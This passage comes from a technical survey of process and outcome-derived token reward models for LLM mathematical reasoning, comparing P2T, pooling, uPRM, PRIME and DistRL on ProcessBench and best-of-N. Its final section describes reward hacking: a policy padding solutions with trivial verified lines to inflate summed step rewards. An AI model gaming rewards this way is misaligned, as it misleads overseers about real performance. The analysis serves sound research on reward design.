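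The size of the effect is less certain. On the 8B model, the combined rule gained 3.8 points when it selected 40% of tokens, but only 0.4 to 1.3 points when it selected 20%, 60%, 80% or all of them. The researchers compared these shares on the same benchmarks they used for their main results, so part of the 40% setting's lead may be luck.

The outcome still pushes every token in a solution in the same direction, and attention determines only how strongly, so the method does not assign rewards in the sense that the other approaches do. If later lines of the pen solution keep returning to the wrong result of 37, that result will be an anchor, and because the final answer is right, training will reinforce it more strongly than an ordinary token. Li and colleagues write that they do not treat attention as an unbiased explanation and do not assess whether each step is correct. The results on shaping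 and return equivalence also do not apply, since the method rescales updates instead of dividing a fixed total.

### Gradient attribution of a step's reward

Gradients measure more directly how a score responds to each token. Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, use them to divide the rewards of an existing PRM. In their method, P2T, a token's influence is the change in its step's reward if an uninformative "null" token took its place. Measuring this directly would require running the PRM once per token. P2T approximates it for all tokens together, using one forward pass and one backward pass:

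$$I_i \approx \nabla_{e_i} R_s \cdot (e_i - e_\varnothing)$$

Here $R_s$ is the reward of step $s$, and $e_i$ and $e_\varnothing$ are the embeddings (the network's input vectors) of the token and the null token. The gradient $\nabla_{e_i} R_s$ measures how the reward would respond to a small change in the token's embedding.

The approximation can be poor, though, because replacing a whole token is not a small change. Suppose the reward is $\sigma(z)$ with $z = 6$, and removing one token would lower $z$ to 0. The reward would fall by 0.50, but the formula gives 0.015 because the sigmoid is almost flat at 6. An error that shrinks all the influences in a step by the same factor does not affect P2T, which uses only their relative sizes.

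P2T takes the absolute values of the influences, divides them by their sum to get weights $w_i$, and sets each token's reward to

$$R_i = R_s + \eta\, w_i R_s$$

with $\eta = 0.5$ by default. It then adds this reward to the token's update strength from GRPO. As an example, take a faulty step with a reward of −0.60 and four tokens.

| Token | Influence on the step's reward | Weight | P2T reward | Signed version |
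|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.30 | 0.30 | −0.69 | −0.51 |
| 2 | −0.10 | 0.10 | −0.63 | −0.63 |
| 3 | −0.50 | 0.50 | −0.75 | −0.75 |
| 4 | +0.10 | 0.10 | −0.63 | −0.57 |

Token 3 lowered the reward the most and correctly receives the largest penalty, but token 1 receives the second-largest penalty even though it raised the reward. P2T discards the information that would prevent this. Wu and colleagues tried the signed version in the last column, which reduces the penalty for helpful tokens, but it did worse (52.6% against 53.8% average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks). They suggest that positive and negative influences may not balance within a step, but leave the question open. Even in the signed version, $\eta = 0.5$ is too small to give any token's reward a different sign from its step's.

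On the same benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with outcome rewards alone reached 48.0%. Adding the PRM's step rewards raised this to 50.6% when every token in a step received the same reward, and to 53.8% when P2T divided each step's reward among its tokens. The last increase is surprisingly large, because the weights in a step sum to 1, so in a step of 50 tokens P2T changes the average token's reward by only 1%. With $\eta = 0.25$, the change is half as big, yet accuracy was still 53.5%. The influence may be concentrated in a few decisive tokens, but the result needs replication.

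The results also depend heavily on the choice of null token. The PRM's padding token gave the 53.8%, a zero vector gave 51.4%, and the end-of-response marker gave 50.3%, no better than leaving the step reward undivided. Wu and colleagues explain that the end marker carries information about whether a response is complete, so inserting it changes the PRM's score instead of only removing a word.

P2T depends on the step labels used to train its PRM, and on their quality, so it is not an outcome-only method. With a weaker PRM, its accuracy was 50.0%, slightly below what the best PRM achieved without dividing credit among tokens. P2T beat PRIME, which learns token rewards from outcome labels during reinforcement learning, by 40.7% to 36.0% across six mathematics and coding benchmarks, but P2T started with a reward model already trained to judge steps.

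The formula needs only a differentiable reward model, so a developer could apply it to an ORM to get signed token credits from outcome labels alone. Wu and colleagues did not test this. The credits would show which tokens affected the ORM's score, but those tokens would not necessarily be the ones that contain mistakes.

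## Comparison with models trained on step labels

The first comparisons of outcome labels with step labels gave different results on easy and hard problems. Uesato and colleagues found in 2022 that an ORM's scores were close to step labels on school arithmetic. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues found that step labels produced a better reward model than final answers on the harder problems in MATH.

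Researchers can now more directly compare outcome-only models with models trained on step labels. ProcessBench tests whether a model finds the first error in a solution, anyone can train on the human step labels in PRM800K, and several groups have built outcome-only methods to score unfinished solutions.

Unless stated otherwise, the scores below are F1 on ProcessBench, in per cent. As a baseline, suppose someone guesses without reading the solutions. They say "no error" with probability $q$ and otherwise name one of the $n$ steps at random, so their accuracies on flawless and flawed solutions are $q$ and $(1-q)/n$. The best choice of $q$ gives

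$$F_1 = \frac{2}{(1+\sqrt{n})^2}$$

which is 22% for solutions with four steps and 14% for solutions with eight.

### The gap to step-labelled models

Nikulkov compared outcome-only models built on Llama 3.1 8B with published PRMs trained on step labels. OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH are the two olympiad-level parts of ProcessBench.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
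| *Outcome labels* | | | | | |
| TCRM, 8B | 68.9 | 47.7 | 34.8 | 28.3 | 44.9 |
| Implicit reward (DPO), 8B | 72.1 | 46.0 | 28.0 | 26.7 | 43.2 |
| The same without its reference model | 57.7 | 42.6 | 34.1 | 36.7 | 42.8 |
| Attention credit, 8B | 38.5 | 29.3 | 16.0 | 15.1 | 24.7 |
| *Step labels* | | | | | |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 72B | 87.3 | 80.6 | 74.3 | 71.1 | 78.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 7B | 82.4 | 77.6 | 67.5 | 66.3 | 73.5 |
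| Qwen model trained on PRM800K, 7B | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

TCRM, which trains the score of every prefix to predict the final score, trails the 72-billion-parameter PRM by 33.4 points. Size explains little of that gap, since the 7-billion-parameter version scores only 4.8 points below the larger one. The PRM trained on PRM800K, also with 7 billion parameters, scores another 17.0 points lower, and TCRM scores 11.6 points below that.

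Even the 11.6-point difference does not isolate the effect of the labels, because the PRM800K model started from a language model specialised in mathematics, TCRM started from a general one, and the two learned from different solutions.

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) introduced the Qwen2.5-Math-PRM models, including the 72B model. Nikulkov mentions that a language model generated the step labels for that paper's PRM, whereas humans labelled the steps in PRM800K. The largest gap in the table is therefore between a model trained on final answers and one trained on step labels generated by another model. Training on human labels, at least in the quantity that PRM800K provides, produced a much weaker PRM than the 72B model.

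The old split between easy and hard problems is still visible. On GSM8K, TCRM and the implicit reward do slightly better than the PRM800K model, but on the other three parts, TCRM is 15 to 16 points behind it. This is probably partly because final answers are less reliable evidence about the steps on hard problems. The training data may also contribute, since the PRM800K model learned from solutions to MATH problems, while Nikulkov tuned the outcome-only models on GSM8K.

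Step labels do not guarantee a good PRM either. Nikulkov lists three 7- and 8-billion-parameter models trained on step labels that score below TCRM, at 26.6, 28.4 and 42.1. The source of the labels seems to matter a great deal. Jia, Fang and colleagues list a PRM built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and trained on Math-Shepherd's resampled labels at 28.9, about half the score of the PRM800K model. (The two papers give identical scores for other published PRMs, so this comparison is safer than most between studies.)

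The subject of the training data also affects TCRM's average, which fell from 44.9 to 23.7 when Nikulkov trained the model on general preference data instead of mathematics solutions.

The attention result is a fairly direct test of that way of dividing credit, because Nikulkov computed it on the mathematics TCRM itself. The model's own prefix scores gave 44.9, and dividing its final score according to attention weights gave 24.7. On the olympiad-level parts, attention credit did little better than the guesser would on eight-step solutions. This is unsurprising because all the credits in a response have the same sign, so a threshold can only separate larger ones from smaller ones.

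### Results with final answers and resampled labels

Jia, Fang and colleagues compared their weakest-link pooling with five other methods, none of which uses human step labels. They trained all six models from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on solutions to the problems in the Math-Shepherd data set.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest-link pooling | 65.7 | 48.7 | 26.2 | 19.9 | 40.2 |
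| PQM | 55.7 | 43.9 | 28.5 | 24.5 | 38.1 |
| Implicit reward (cross-entropy) | 45.2 | 36.3 | 23.5 | 25.1 | 32.5 |
| OmegaPRM | 44.8 | 37.1 | 22.9 | 18.4 | 30.8 |
| SCAN | 60.6 | 33.9 | 15.0 | 6.8 | 29.1 |
| Math-Shepherd | 59.2 | 31.1 | 12.7 | 8.1 | 27.8 |

The pooling and implicit models learned only from final answers. The other four also rely on resampling. Math-Shepherd labels a step correct if any continuation reaches the right answer, and SCAN cleans such labels using the confidence of the model that wrote the solutions. OmegaPRM searches a tree of continuations and keeps success rates as soft labels. PQM learns to rank steps by their Q-values, which requires estimating where the first error is.

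Pooling has the best average without any resampling. Its lead is larger with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, where it averages 37.6 and the second-place implicit reward averages 30.9. On the 7B model, however, its lead comes entirely from GSM8K and MATH, and PQM does better on both olympiad-level parts.

F1 doesn't show which kind of mistake a model makes. On Omni-MATH, the Math-Shepherd model passes 91.3% of flawless solutions but locates only 4.2% of errors. Its lenient training labels probably contribute to this. Jia, Fang and colleagues also used its step predictions without adjustment, and a stricter cut-off might have raised its score. The implicit model has the highest F1 of the six on Omni-MATH and locates 24.1% of the errors, more than any other method in the table, but it passes only 26.1% of the flawless solutions.

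In one of the researchers' examples, the pooling model correctly locates an error in a solution that counts the ways to seat 14 debate delegates in a row with each country's delegates together. The first two steps are right, but the third multiplies 6 by 518,400 and gets 3,104,400 instead of 3,110,400. The model, which was trained without any step labels, gives error probabilities of 0.14, 0.07, 0.99 and 0.99 after the four steps.

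### Why implicit rewards score 43 in one study and 25 in another

Nikulkov reports 43.2 for the DPO version of the implicit reward and 42.8 for the cross-entropy version. Jia, Fang and colleagues report 32.5 for the cross-entropy version. Gao and colleagues report between 25.4 and 42.2, depending on the language model they started from. Their table below also includes IPVRM, which trains the log-ratio on every prefix. The best-of-N columns give accuracy averaged over two mathematics benchmarks and over N = 4, 16 and 64.

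| Starting model | F1, implicit reward | F1, IPVRM | Best-of-N, implicit reward | Best-of-N, IPVRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 25.4 | 39.1 | 25.1 | 28.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 27.9 | 34.0 | 8.4 | 8.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 30.0 | 38.3 | 20.3 | 20.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 42.2 | 45.6 | 46.7 | 46.8 |

The starting model alone can therefore change the score by almost 17 points, and it also affects how much IPVRM helps. The often-quoted improvement from 25.4 to 39.1 is the largest of the four, while the gain on the 8B model is only 3.4 points. Gao and colleagues also tested Q-RM, a token-level reward model that learns from pairs of responses and does not use log-ratios. It scored 45.3 on the 8B model, so at that size training the log-ratio on prefixes had almost no advantage over a good explicit model.

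Format is another likely cause. Gao and colleagues trained on solutions that divide the reasoning into labelled actions such as "ASSESS", "ADVANCE" and "VERIFY", but ProcessBench solutions have a different format. They argue that implicit rewards capture regularities of the training format, which help to rank similar solutions but not to check solutions written differently. Similarly, Razin and colleagues found that implicit rewards depend heavily on wording.

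Results also depend on how steps are scored. According to Gao and colleagues, earlier work scored a step by the log-ratio of all tokens up to the end of the step. They used only the step's own tokens, which raised F1 for every implicit model. Nikulkov tried three ways of comparing scores before and after a step and kept the best one for each model.

The choice of threshold may explain part of the low score in Jia, Fang and colleagues' study. They used a threshold of 0.5 for the implicit reward on the 7B model and 0.4 on the 3B model, with $\beta = 0.05$. If these thresholds apply to the sigmoid of the log-ratio scaled by $\beta$, as in the earlier work, text fails at 0.5 when training made it even slightly less likely, but fails at 0.4 only when training made it more than about 3,300 times less likely. The pass rates on flawless GSM8K solutions fit this explanation, at 40.4% for the 7B model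 and 82.4% for the 3B model. A threshold between 0.4 and 0.5 might have suited the 7B model much better.

### The same solutions with and without step labels

Comparing published PRMs can't isolate the effect of step labels, because the models differ in too many other ways. Jia, Fang and colleagues also ran an experiment that held almost everything else fixed, in which they trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, in several ways on the 30,000 PRM800K solutions from their label-noise test.

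The step-supervised version was trained on a label for every step. Steps before the first annotated error were labeled correct, and the error and every step after it were labeled incorrect. The pooling versions were trained on one label per solution. Besides their own softmax-weighted pooling, the researchers tried four functions common in multiple-instance learning, including a plain average and learned attention.

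Softmax-weighted pooling with a temperature of 0.2 did best among the pooling functions, averaging 64.3. Its scores on the four parts, from easiest to hardest, were 78.1, 69.2, 57.2 and 52.8. Jia, Fang and colleagues say this closely matches the step-supervised model. If so, the model learned to locate errors from outcome labels almost as well as it would have from step labels.

However, the researchers derived the solution labels from the human step labels, as in the noise test, rather than from final answers. They did this to remove the noise caused by solutions that reach the right answer through wrong steps. These solutions were labeled "incorrect", whereas an answer checker would have labeled them "correct".

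Labelling whether a solution contains an error also takes no less work than labelling its steps, because an annotator has to read until the first mistake and then knows its position. The experiment shows that a model can learn without being given that position, but not that checking the final answer is an adequate substitute for reading the solution.

The balance of the data probably helped too. Pooling relies on correct solutions to avoid treating valid opening steps as likely errors, and half the solutions here had no errors. On hard problems, most of a policy's own solutions may be wrong, which would leave fewer correct ones to pool.

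A second experiment of the same design gives exact numbers for both kinds of supervision. It used MMLU-Pro-CoT, with 67,337 training solutions and 8,360 test solutions from 14 subjects.

| Training labels | Errors located | Flawless solutions passed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 77.1% | 36.4% | 49.5 |
| One per solution, derived from step labels | 75.6% | 33.1% | 46.0 |

Here, training without the positions of the errors lowered the score by 3.4 points. Both models reject about two thirds of the flawless solutions, so neither would be well suited to checking someone's work.

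The pooling score of 64.3 is far above the 40.2 that the same method reached with final-answer labels, but the starting model, the solutions and the temperature also changed between the two experiments. Repeating the training with the same 30,000 solutions labelled by their final answers would show how much of the difference is due to the labels.

### How often the final answer hides an error

How much that difference matters depends on how often solutions with right answers contain wrong steps. In ProcessBench, the rate is 51.8% for Omni-MATH, so if a reward model were trained on similar solutions, more than half of the "correct" labels would be attached to flawed reasoning. For GSM8K, the rate is only 3.5%. Jia, Fang and colleagues cite *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models* for the same problem and say that it happens "occasionally", which is a fair description for the school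 arithmetic in GSM8K but not for the olympiad problems in Omni-MATH.

Their own noise test covered this range only up to 20%. The average F1 was 64.3 without noise, 62.4 with 5% or 10% noise, 62.8 with 15% and 62.0 with 20%.

The scores do not fall steadily as the noise increases, which suggests that chance affects them. On GSM8K, the score was 72.8 with 5% noise and 76.4 with 10%. If two similar training runs can differ by more than 3 points on one part of the benchmark, small differences elsewhere in these experiments may also be due to chance, as may the close match between pooling and step supervision.

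### Step labels used for tuning

The pooling temperature was chosen on the MATH part of ProcessBench, so it depends on step labels, as does at least one other setting. ProcessBench's standard procedure allows such tuning, since it selects a setting on one part of the benchmark and applies it to all four.

Jia, Fang and colleagues also used the MATH part to set thresholds for the implicit reward, OmegaPRM and PQM. Nikulkov used the GSM8K part to choose a threshold and a scoring rule for each outcome-only model. For MMLU-Pro-CoT, the pooling temperature came from 8,401 development examples with step labels.

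In Nikulkov's results, TCRM ranks first among outcome-only models only when the average includes GSM8K, the part of the benchmark used for tuning. Over the other three parts, TCRM averages 36.9, the DPO implicit reward averages 33.6, and the DPO model without its reference model averages 37.8.

In Jia, Fang and colleagues' 7B results, pooling leads PQM by an average of 2.1 points over all four parts. Without MATH, the lead shrinks to about 1 point (37.3 to 36.2). The 3B results are more convincing because the researchers chose the temperature on the 7B model, and pooling still leads the implicit reward by 36.0 to 29.8 without MATH.

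The step-labelled data consists of only about 400 solutions for GSM8K and 1,000 for MATH, and it determines only one or two settings. But those settings control which steps count as errors, so a developer who wants to locate errors with an outcome-only model should expect to annotate at least a few hundred solutions. Those solutions should resemble the ones the model will check, because the best pooling temperature varies between data sets.

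### A process reward model without outcome labels

Gadetsky and colleagues used neither step labels nor outcome labels. They trained their unsupervised PRM, uPRM, on PRM800K solutions with all human labels removed, and they did not check the final answers. The training signal comes from an ordinary instruction-tuned language model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

The method inserts a plus or minus sign after each step and asks how probable the language model finds those signs. Let $p_t^+$ be the probability of a plus after step $t$, and $p_t^-$ that of a minus. The score for a first error at step $j$ is

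$$S(j) = \log p_j^- + \sum_{t<j}\log p_t^+$$

Suppose the probabilities of a plus after steps 1, 2 and 3 are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. The probability that the first error is at step 1 is 0.1. For step 2 it is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and for step 3 it is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.50. The remaining 0.22 is the probability of no error. Choosing the most probable option gives step 3 and requires no tuned threshold.

Gadetsky and colleagues score many solutions together, one after another in the same text, so that earlier solutions and their proposed error positions serve as examples for later ones. They then use reinforcement learning to train a PRM, built on the same language model, to propose positions with a high joint score. They correct for the fact that this score can become too high when every solution has the same proposed position, whether or not it is right. The trained PRM scores one solution at a time,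 like other PRMs.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model scoring each solution separately | 49.8 | 42.8 | 29.4 | 26.6 |
| uPRM | 58.3 | 52.6 | 42.7 | 39.8 |

uPRM averages 48.4, compared with 37.2 for the same language model without this training. The improvement is largest on olympiad-level problems, where outcome-only methods are weakest.

A 14-billion-parameter model has already learned a good deal of mathematics, so this result does not show that labels are unnecessary, although Gadetsky and colleagues say that the model's earlier training included no step labels for reasoning. The outcome-only methods also start from capable language models, which raises the question of how much of their ability to find errors comes from the outcome labels. Jia, Fang and colleagues list a score of 32.6 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct when it is simply prompted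 to find the error. Their implicit reward model of about the same size scored 32.5 after training on final answers, although it started from the mathematical version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which scores only 19.9 when prompted.

### Choosing solutions and finding errors are different skills

Many papers also support their PRMs with best-of-N results, which measure how well a PRM selects correct solutions rather than how well it locates errors. Suppose two PRMs both give 0.9 to each step of a correct four-step solution, for a product of 0.66. In a wrong solution with its first error at step 3, one PRM gives the steps 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, and the other gives them 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. The products are 0.02 and 0.07, so both PRMs choose the correct solution. With a threshold of 0.5, the first PRM correctly places the first error at step 3, but the second places it at step 4.

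Jia, Fang and colleagues show how far the two skills can diverge. They used the six 7B reward models to choose among 8, 32 or 64 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems. The solutions came from three language models.

| Method | How step scores combine | Average best-of-N accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest-link pooling | Product | 55.2% | 40.2 |
| SCAN | Product | 54.2% | 29.1 |
| Math-Shepherd | Product | 53.8% | 27.8 |
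| PQM | Minimum | 52.0% | 38.1 |
| Implicit reward | Minimum | 49.6% | 32.5 |
| OmegaPRM | Minimum | 46.1% | 30.8 |

SCAN and Math-Shepherd were the worst at finding errors but the second and third best at choosing solutions. The researchers suggest that pooling ranks solutions well because it makes the model attend to mistakes in the reasoning. That may be true, but it cannot explain why SCAN and Math-Shepherd also did well. The top three methods all multiply step scores, and the three that use the minimum rank below them. Each baseline uses its own rule for combining step scores, so part of the difference may come from the rule rather than the reward model.

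Majority voting, which picks the most common answer and needs no reward model, averaged 50.2%, slightly more than the implicit reward. How much a reward model adds depends on which model generates the solutions. With 64 solutions from Mistral-7B, pooling reached 35.4% and majority voting 22.8%. With 64 from the stronger Qwen2.5-7B, they reached 71.4% and 70.6%, a difference well within the margin of error for 500 problems.

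Giving more weight to later prefixes in IPVRM's loss improved its choice of solutions but lowered its F1 score. On Qwen3 0.6B, the version that favoured later prefixes chose correct MATH solutions 46.5% of the time and had an F1 of 37.2, compared with 43.1% and 40.1 for the version that favoured earlier prefixes. Gao and colleagues found the same pattern on Llama 3.2 1B.

Gadetsky and colleagues used ten PRMs to choose among eight solutions to each problem by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. Averaged over three benchmarks, every PRM chose a correct solution between 60.0% and 60.8% of the time. uPRM reached 60.1%, a model trained in the same setup with PRM800K's step labels reached 60.0%, and two implicit reward models reached 60.0% and 60.1%. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which has an F1 of 73.5, reached 60.6%, compared with 60.0% for a PRM with an F1 of 26.6.

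Gadetsky and colleagues conclude that a PRM can be useful without being excellent at locating errors. Their results support that for this task, but they also show that the task does little to distinguish better PRMs from worse ones. A perfect chooser would have reached 69.1%, yet even the best error-finder among the ten achieved almost none of the possible improvement. Differences appear with a weaker solution writer and more solutions. On Mistral's 64 solutions, the six methods in the previous table ranged from 17.2% to 35.4%.

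## Training a policy on outcome-derived dense rewards

Choosing among finished solutions hardly tests a reward model's individual step scores. Reinforcement learning trains the policy directly on those scores, so better credit assignment should matter more there. But the policy can also learn to exploit the reward model's errors.

### How token rewards enter an update

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy in the direction

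$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} A_t\,\nabla\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big]$$

A positive $A_t$ makes token $t$ more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. The simplest estimate of $A_t$ is the sum of all rewards from token $t$ onwards, minus a baseline. The baseline may depend on the prefix, but not on token $t$ or anything after it. Any such baseline leaves the average update unchanged, and a good one makes individual updates less noisy.

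In the two-token example, where only AA is correct, an outcome-only learner with a baseline of 0.25 assigns a credit of +0.75 to an opening A if the response is AA and −0.25 if it is AB. The average of +0.25 is right, but each sample is off by 0.5. A learner that credited the opening A only with the change in prefix value it causes would assign +0.25 every time.

That shortcut depends on the credits being right. Under the reversed division, an opening A has a credit of −1.00, so the same learner would stop writing it. Adding the later credits corrects the error and gives −1.00 + 1.75 = 0.75 and −1.00 + 0.75 = −0.25, the same values the outcome-only learner had. Credits that add up to the outcome therefore can't bias a learner that sums them to the end, but they don't reduce the noise for the opening token either.

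PPO usually uses generalised advantage estimation, which multiplies the credit $k$ tokens ahead by $\lambda^k$. Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives the full sum, while $\lambda = 0$ keeps only the token's own credit. At $\lambda = 0.95$, a credit 100 tokens later is reduced to 0.6% of its size. Lowering $\lambda$ reduces noise but makes the estimate depend more on accurate credits.

### PRIME

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, train a policy and an implicit reward model side by side. Their algorithm, PRIME, begins with three copies of one language model, which serve as the policy, the reward model and the fixed reference model. Each iteration has six stages:

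1. The policy writes four solutions to each of 256 problems.
2. A program checks them. A mathematical answer earns 1 or 0, and code earns the share of unit tests it passes.
3. A filter drops problems whose success rate is too high or too low.
4. The reward model and the reference model score every token by its log-ratio, with $\beta = 0.05$.
5. The reward model takes a training step on the same solutions and outcome labels, using the cross-entropy loss.
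6. The policy takes a PPO step, which limits how far one update can move a token's probability.

The advantage in the last stage adds a dense part and an outcome part. For token $t$ of solution $i$, without discounting,

$$A^i_t = \sum_{s=t}^{T_i}\big(r^i_s - \bar r^{\,-i}\big) + \big(R^i - \bar R^{\,-i}\big)$$

Here $r^i_s$ is the implicit reward of token $s$ and $R^i$ is the outcome. The barred terms are averages over the other solutions to the same problem. The implicit reward is averaged per token and the outcome per solution. (The printed formula subtracts the other solutions' total implicit rewards, but the text describes an average, and the GRPO version divides by length.) The other solutions' average is called a leave-one-out baseline, and RLOO is the algorithm that uses it with outcomes alone.

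At the start, the reward model is identical to the reference model, so every log-ratio is 0 and PRIME is the same as RLOO. The dense part grows as the reward model learns, and the formula doesn't keep it smaller than the outcome part. Suppose two of four solutions are right. A wrong solution then has an outcome part of −0.67. If it has 1,000 tokens left and their rewards average 0.001 more than in the other solutions, the dense part is +1.0, so the update makes the wrong solution more likely. With $\beta = 0.05$, that requires log-ratios only 0.02 higher on average.

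### Gains over outcome-only training

Cui and colleagues started from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for mathematics, fine-tuned on 230,000 worked examples. They added PRIME's dense rewards to four reinforcement learning algorithms and trained each version for 240 steps. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics and two coding benchmarks. The fine-tuned model scored 28.8 before this training.

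| Algorithm | Outcome only | With PRIME's rewards |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 38.1 | 41.0 |
| REINFORCE | 36.0 | 37.8 |
| GRPO | 36.1 | 37.8 |
| PPO | 35.8 | 39.4 |

The dense rewards help in all four cases. For RLOO, the paper reports a control average of 36.9, which would make the gain 4.1 points, but the seven individual control scores average 38.1, which makes the gain 2.9. The comparison uses equal numbers of training steps, but PRIME uses more computation because it also has to run and train a second 7-billion-parameter model.

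The paper's larger figures need more careful reading. The 15.1-point improvement in its abstract compares PRIME after 592 steps with the fine-tuned model, whereas the outcome-only control was trained for 240 steps. PRIME's 2.5-fold gain in efficiency was measured by reward on the training problems. On the test benchmarks, PRIME averaged 36.5 after 160 steps, below the average the control reached by step 240.

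Gao and colleagues later compared PRIME with outcome-only GRPO on four smaller or newer models and found much less benefit. PRIME was 0.7 points ahead on Qwen3 0.6B and 0.9 ahead on Qwen3 8B, but 0.3 behind on Llama 3.2 1B and 0.6 behind on Llama 3.2 3B. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, and this may explain part of the difference from the earlier results.

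### Is the division among tokens responsible?

The implicit reward model can also serve as a baseline instead of a reward. Let $q_t$ be the sum of the first $t$ token rewards. In the simplest version of each, the advantages are

$$A_t^{\text{baseline}} = R - q_{t-1}, \qquad A_t^{\text{reward}} = R + (q_T - q_{t-1})$$

Cui and colleagues tested PRMs as value models, which provide a baseline, and as reward models, training the 7B model for 240 steps. The score was 36.0 with the outcome reward alone, 36.6 with the PRM as a value model and 37.8 with the PRM as a reward model. They conclude that PRMs work better as reward models than as value models.

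But the two formulas differ only by $q_T$, the reward model's score for the complete solution, which is the same for every token. Both contain the same token-level term, so any gain of the reward version over the baseline version came from a second reward for the whole response, not from dividing credit among tokens. A control that gave every token $R + q_T$ would show how much the division contributes.

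The baseline version is also safer, because it subtracts a quantity that depends only on the prefix and so can't change which policy is best. Adding $q_T$ can change the best policy, because a policy may raise that score without solving more problems.

### Updating tokens that the policy did not write

An ordinary policy gradient uses rewards only for the tokens in the sampled response. An implicit reward model computes a log-ratio for every possible next token in the same pass, so training can also use rewards for tokens that were not sampled. Distribution-Level RL (DistRL), from Gao and colleagues, does this for each token whose probability under the policy was at least 0.1.

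This should reduce noise, because the policy can learn about an alternative without having to sample it. The risk is that an alternative the policy never sampled has no verified outcome, so its update relies entirely on the reward model.

DistRL gives a candidate token $a$ after prefix $s$ the credit $\beta\log(\pi_\phi(a\mid s)/\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s))$, where $\pi_\phi$ is the reward model and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that wrote the batch. If the learner weighted all possible tokens by their probability under the policy, its first step would be exactly a step that reduces the KL divergence from the policy to $\pi_\phi$, so the policy would learn to write like the reward model. This is worrying for implicit reward models in general, because Yuan and colleagues found that most of theirs solved fewer problems than the model they started from.

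The table gives results for Qwen3 0.6B, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks with eight samples per problem. The GRPO and DistRL columns both use verified outcomes and the reward model's credits for sampled tokens. The DistRL column also uses the candidates.

| Reward model | GRPO | DistRL |
|---|---|---|
| None (outcome only) | 14.5 | – |
| Implicit reward, DPO | 14.0 | 14.1 |
| Implicit reward, cross-entropy | 13.3 | 14.7 |
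| IPVRM | 16.3 | 16.7 |

Under GRPO, the two ordinary implicit rewards did worse than no dense reward. IPVRM, which trains the log-ratio on every prefix, scored 1.8 points higher than the outcome-only control and 2.3 higher than the DPO rewards. Adding DistRL raised the score by another 0.4. The gains were larger on Qwen3 8B, where the score rose from 33.5 with outcomes alone to 36.3 with IPVRM and 37.7 with DistRL added. On the two Llama models, the total gain was about half a point.

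The researchers corrected for the imbalance between right and wrong solutions when they updated IPVRM during training, and this accounts for some of its lead. Without that correction, DistRL with IPVRM scored 15.4, compared with 14.7 for the cross-entropy reward, which had no correction either. So about 0.7 points of the 2.0-point gap in the table come from training on prefixes and 1.3 from the correction.

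Gao and colleagues say that DistRL brings limited gains with unreliable rewards and works best with IPVRM. IPVRM does have the best total, but the largest gain from adding candidates, 1.4 points, came with the cross-entropy reward, which was the worst of the three at finding errors. So the experiment doesn't show that scoring unsampled tokens amplifies a bad reward model's mistakes.

This was a weak test of that concern. With a cut-off of 0.1, each position had only 1.33 candidates on average, so there was usually no alternative to update, and the candidate term had a weight of only 0.1 in the loss. Lower cut-offs would expose the policy to more of the reward model's unchecked scores.

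DistRL adds little overhead once the reward model is in place. On the 0.6B model, it used 2% more peak memory than GRPO with the same reward model, and its steps took no longer. This comparison excludes the computation IPVRM itself requires, so it is not a compute-matched comparison with the outcome-only control.

### One model for rewards and values

PPO normally trains a separate value model to supply the prefix values in its baseline. TCRM's score at each token approximates the expected final score, so TCRM can supply these values in addition to the final reward. Nikulkov tried three versions: training a full value model initialized as a copy of TCRM, training only an adapter on top of a frozen TCRM, and using TCRM without further training. The control was PPO with a standard reward model and a separate value model.

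The frozen version reduced peak GPU memory by 27% and the time per training step by 19%. Its policy's KL divergence from the starting model was also 26% lower, while validation scores from a reward model stayed comparable. The evidence that people might notice no difference comes from the adapter version. A language model preferred its answers 33.7% of the time and the control's 34.3%, and the remaining verdicts were ties or depended on the order of the answers. For the frozen version, the evidence of equal quality is the reward-model scores, which are a weaker check because a policy can learn to raise them without giving better answers.

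Outcome-derived dense rewards are appealing partly because they give the policy a better start. A standard value model took 20 to 30 steps to become accurate, and the policy was already learning from its estimates during that time. Freezing the policy for 25 steps to let the value model catch up gave worse results than ordinary PPO.

TCRM saved resources here without improving the policy. Similarly, in PRIME's baseline experiment, replacing PPO's value model with the implicit reward model raised the average only from 35.8 to 36.6. Better prefix values seem to help less than one might expect when the policy also receives verified or final rewards for every response.

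### How a policy exploits summed rewards

A policy that maximises a sum of step rewards can increase its total reward by writing more steps. In this example, a PRM gives each step a score between 0 and 1, and the third of four steps is wrong.

| Step | Reward | Sum from this step on | Minimum-form return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 2.9 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| 3 (wrong) | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
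| 4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

Suppose the policy appends ten lines such as "48 is indeed equal to 48", each with a reward of 0.9. The solution's total reward rises from 2.9 to 11.9, and the wrong step's return rises from 1.1 to 10.1. This gain of 9 outweighs a verified reward of 1 for a right answer. If the rewards were mostly negative, the same policy would learn to stop as early as possible.

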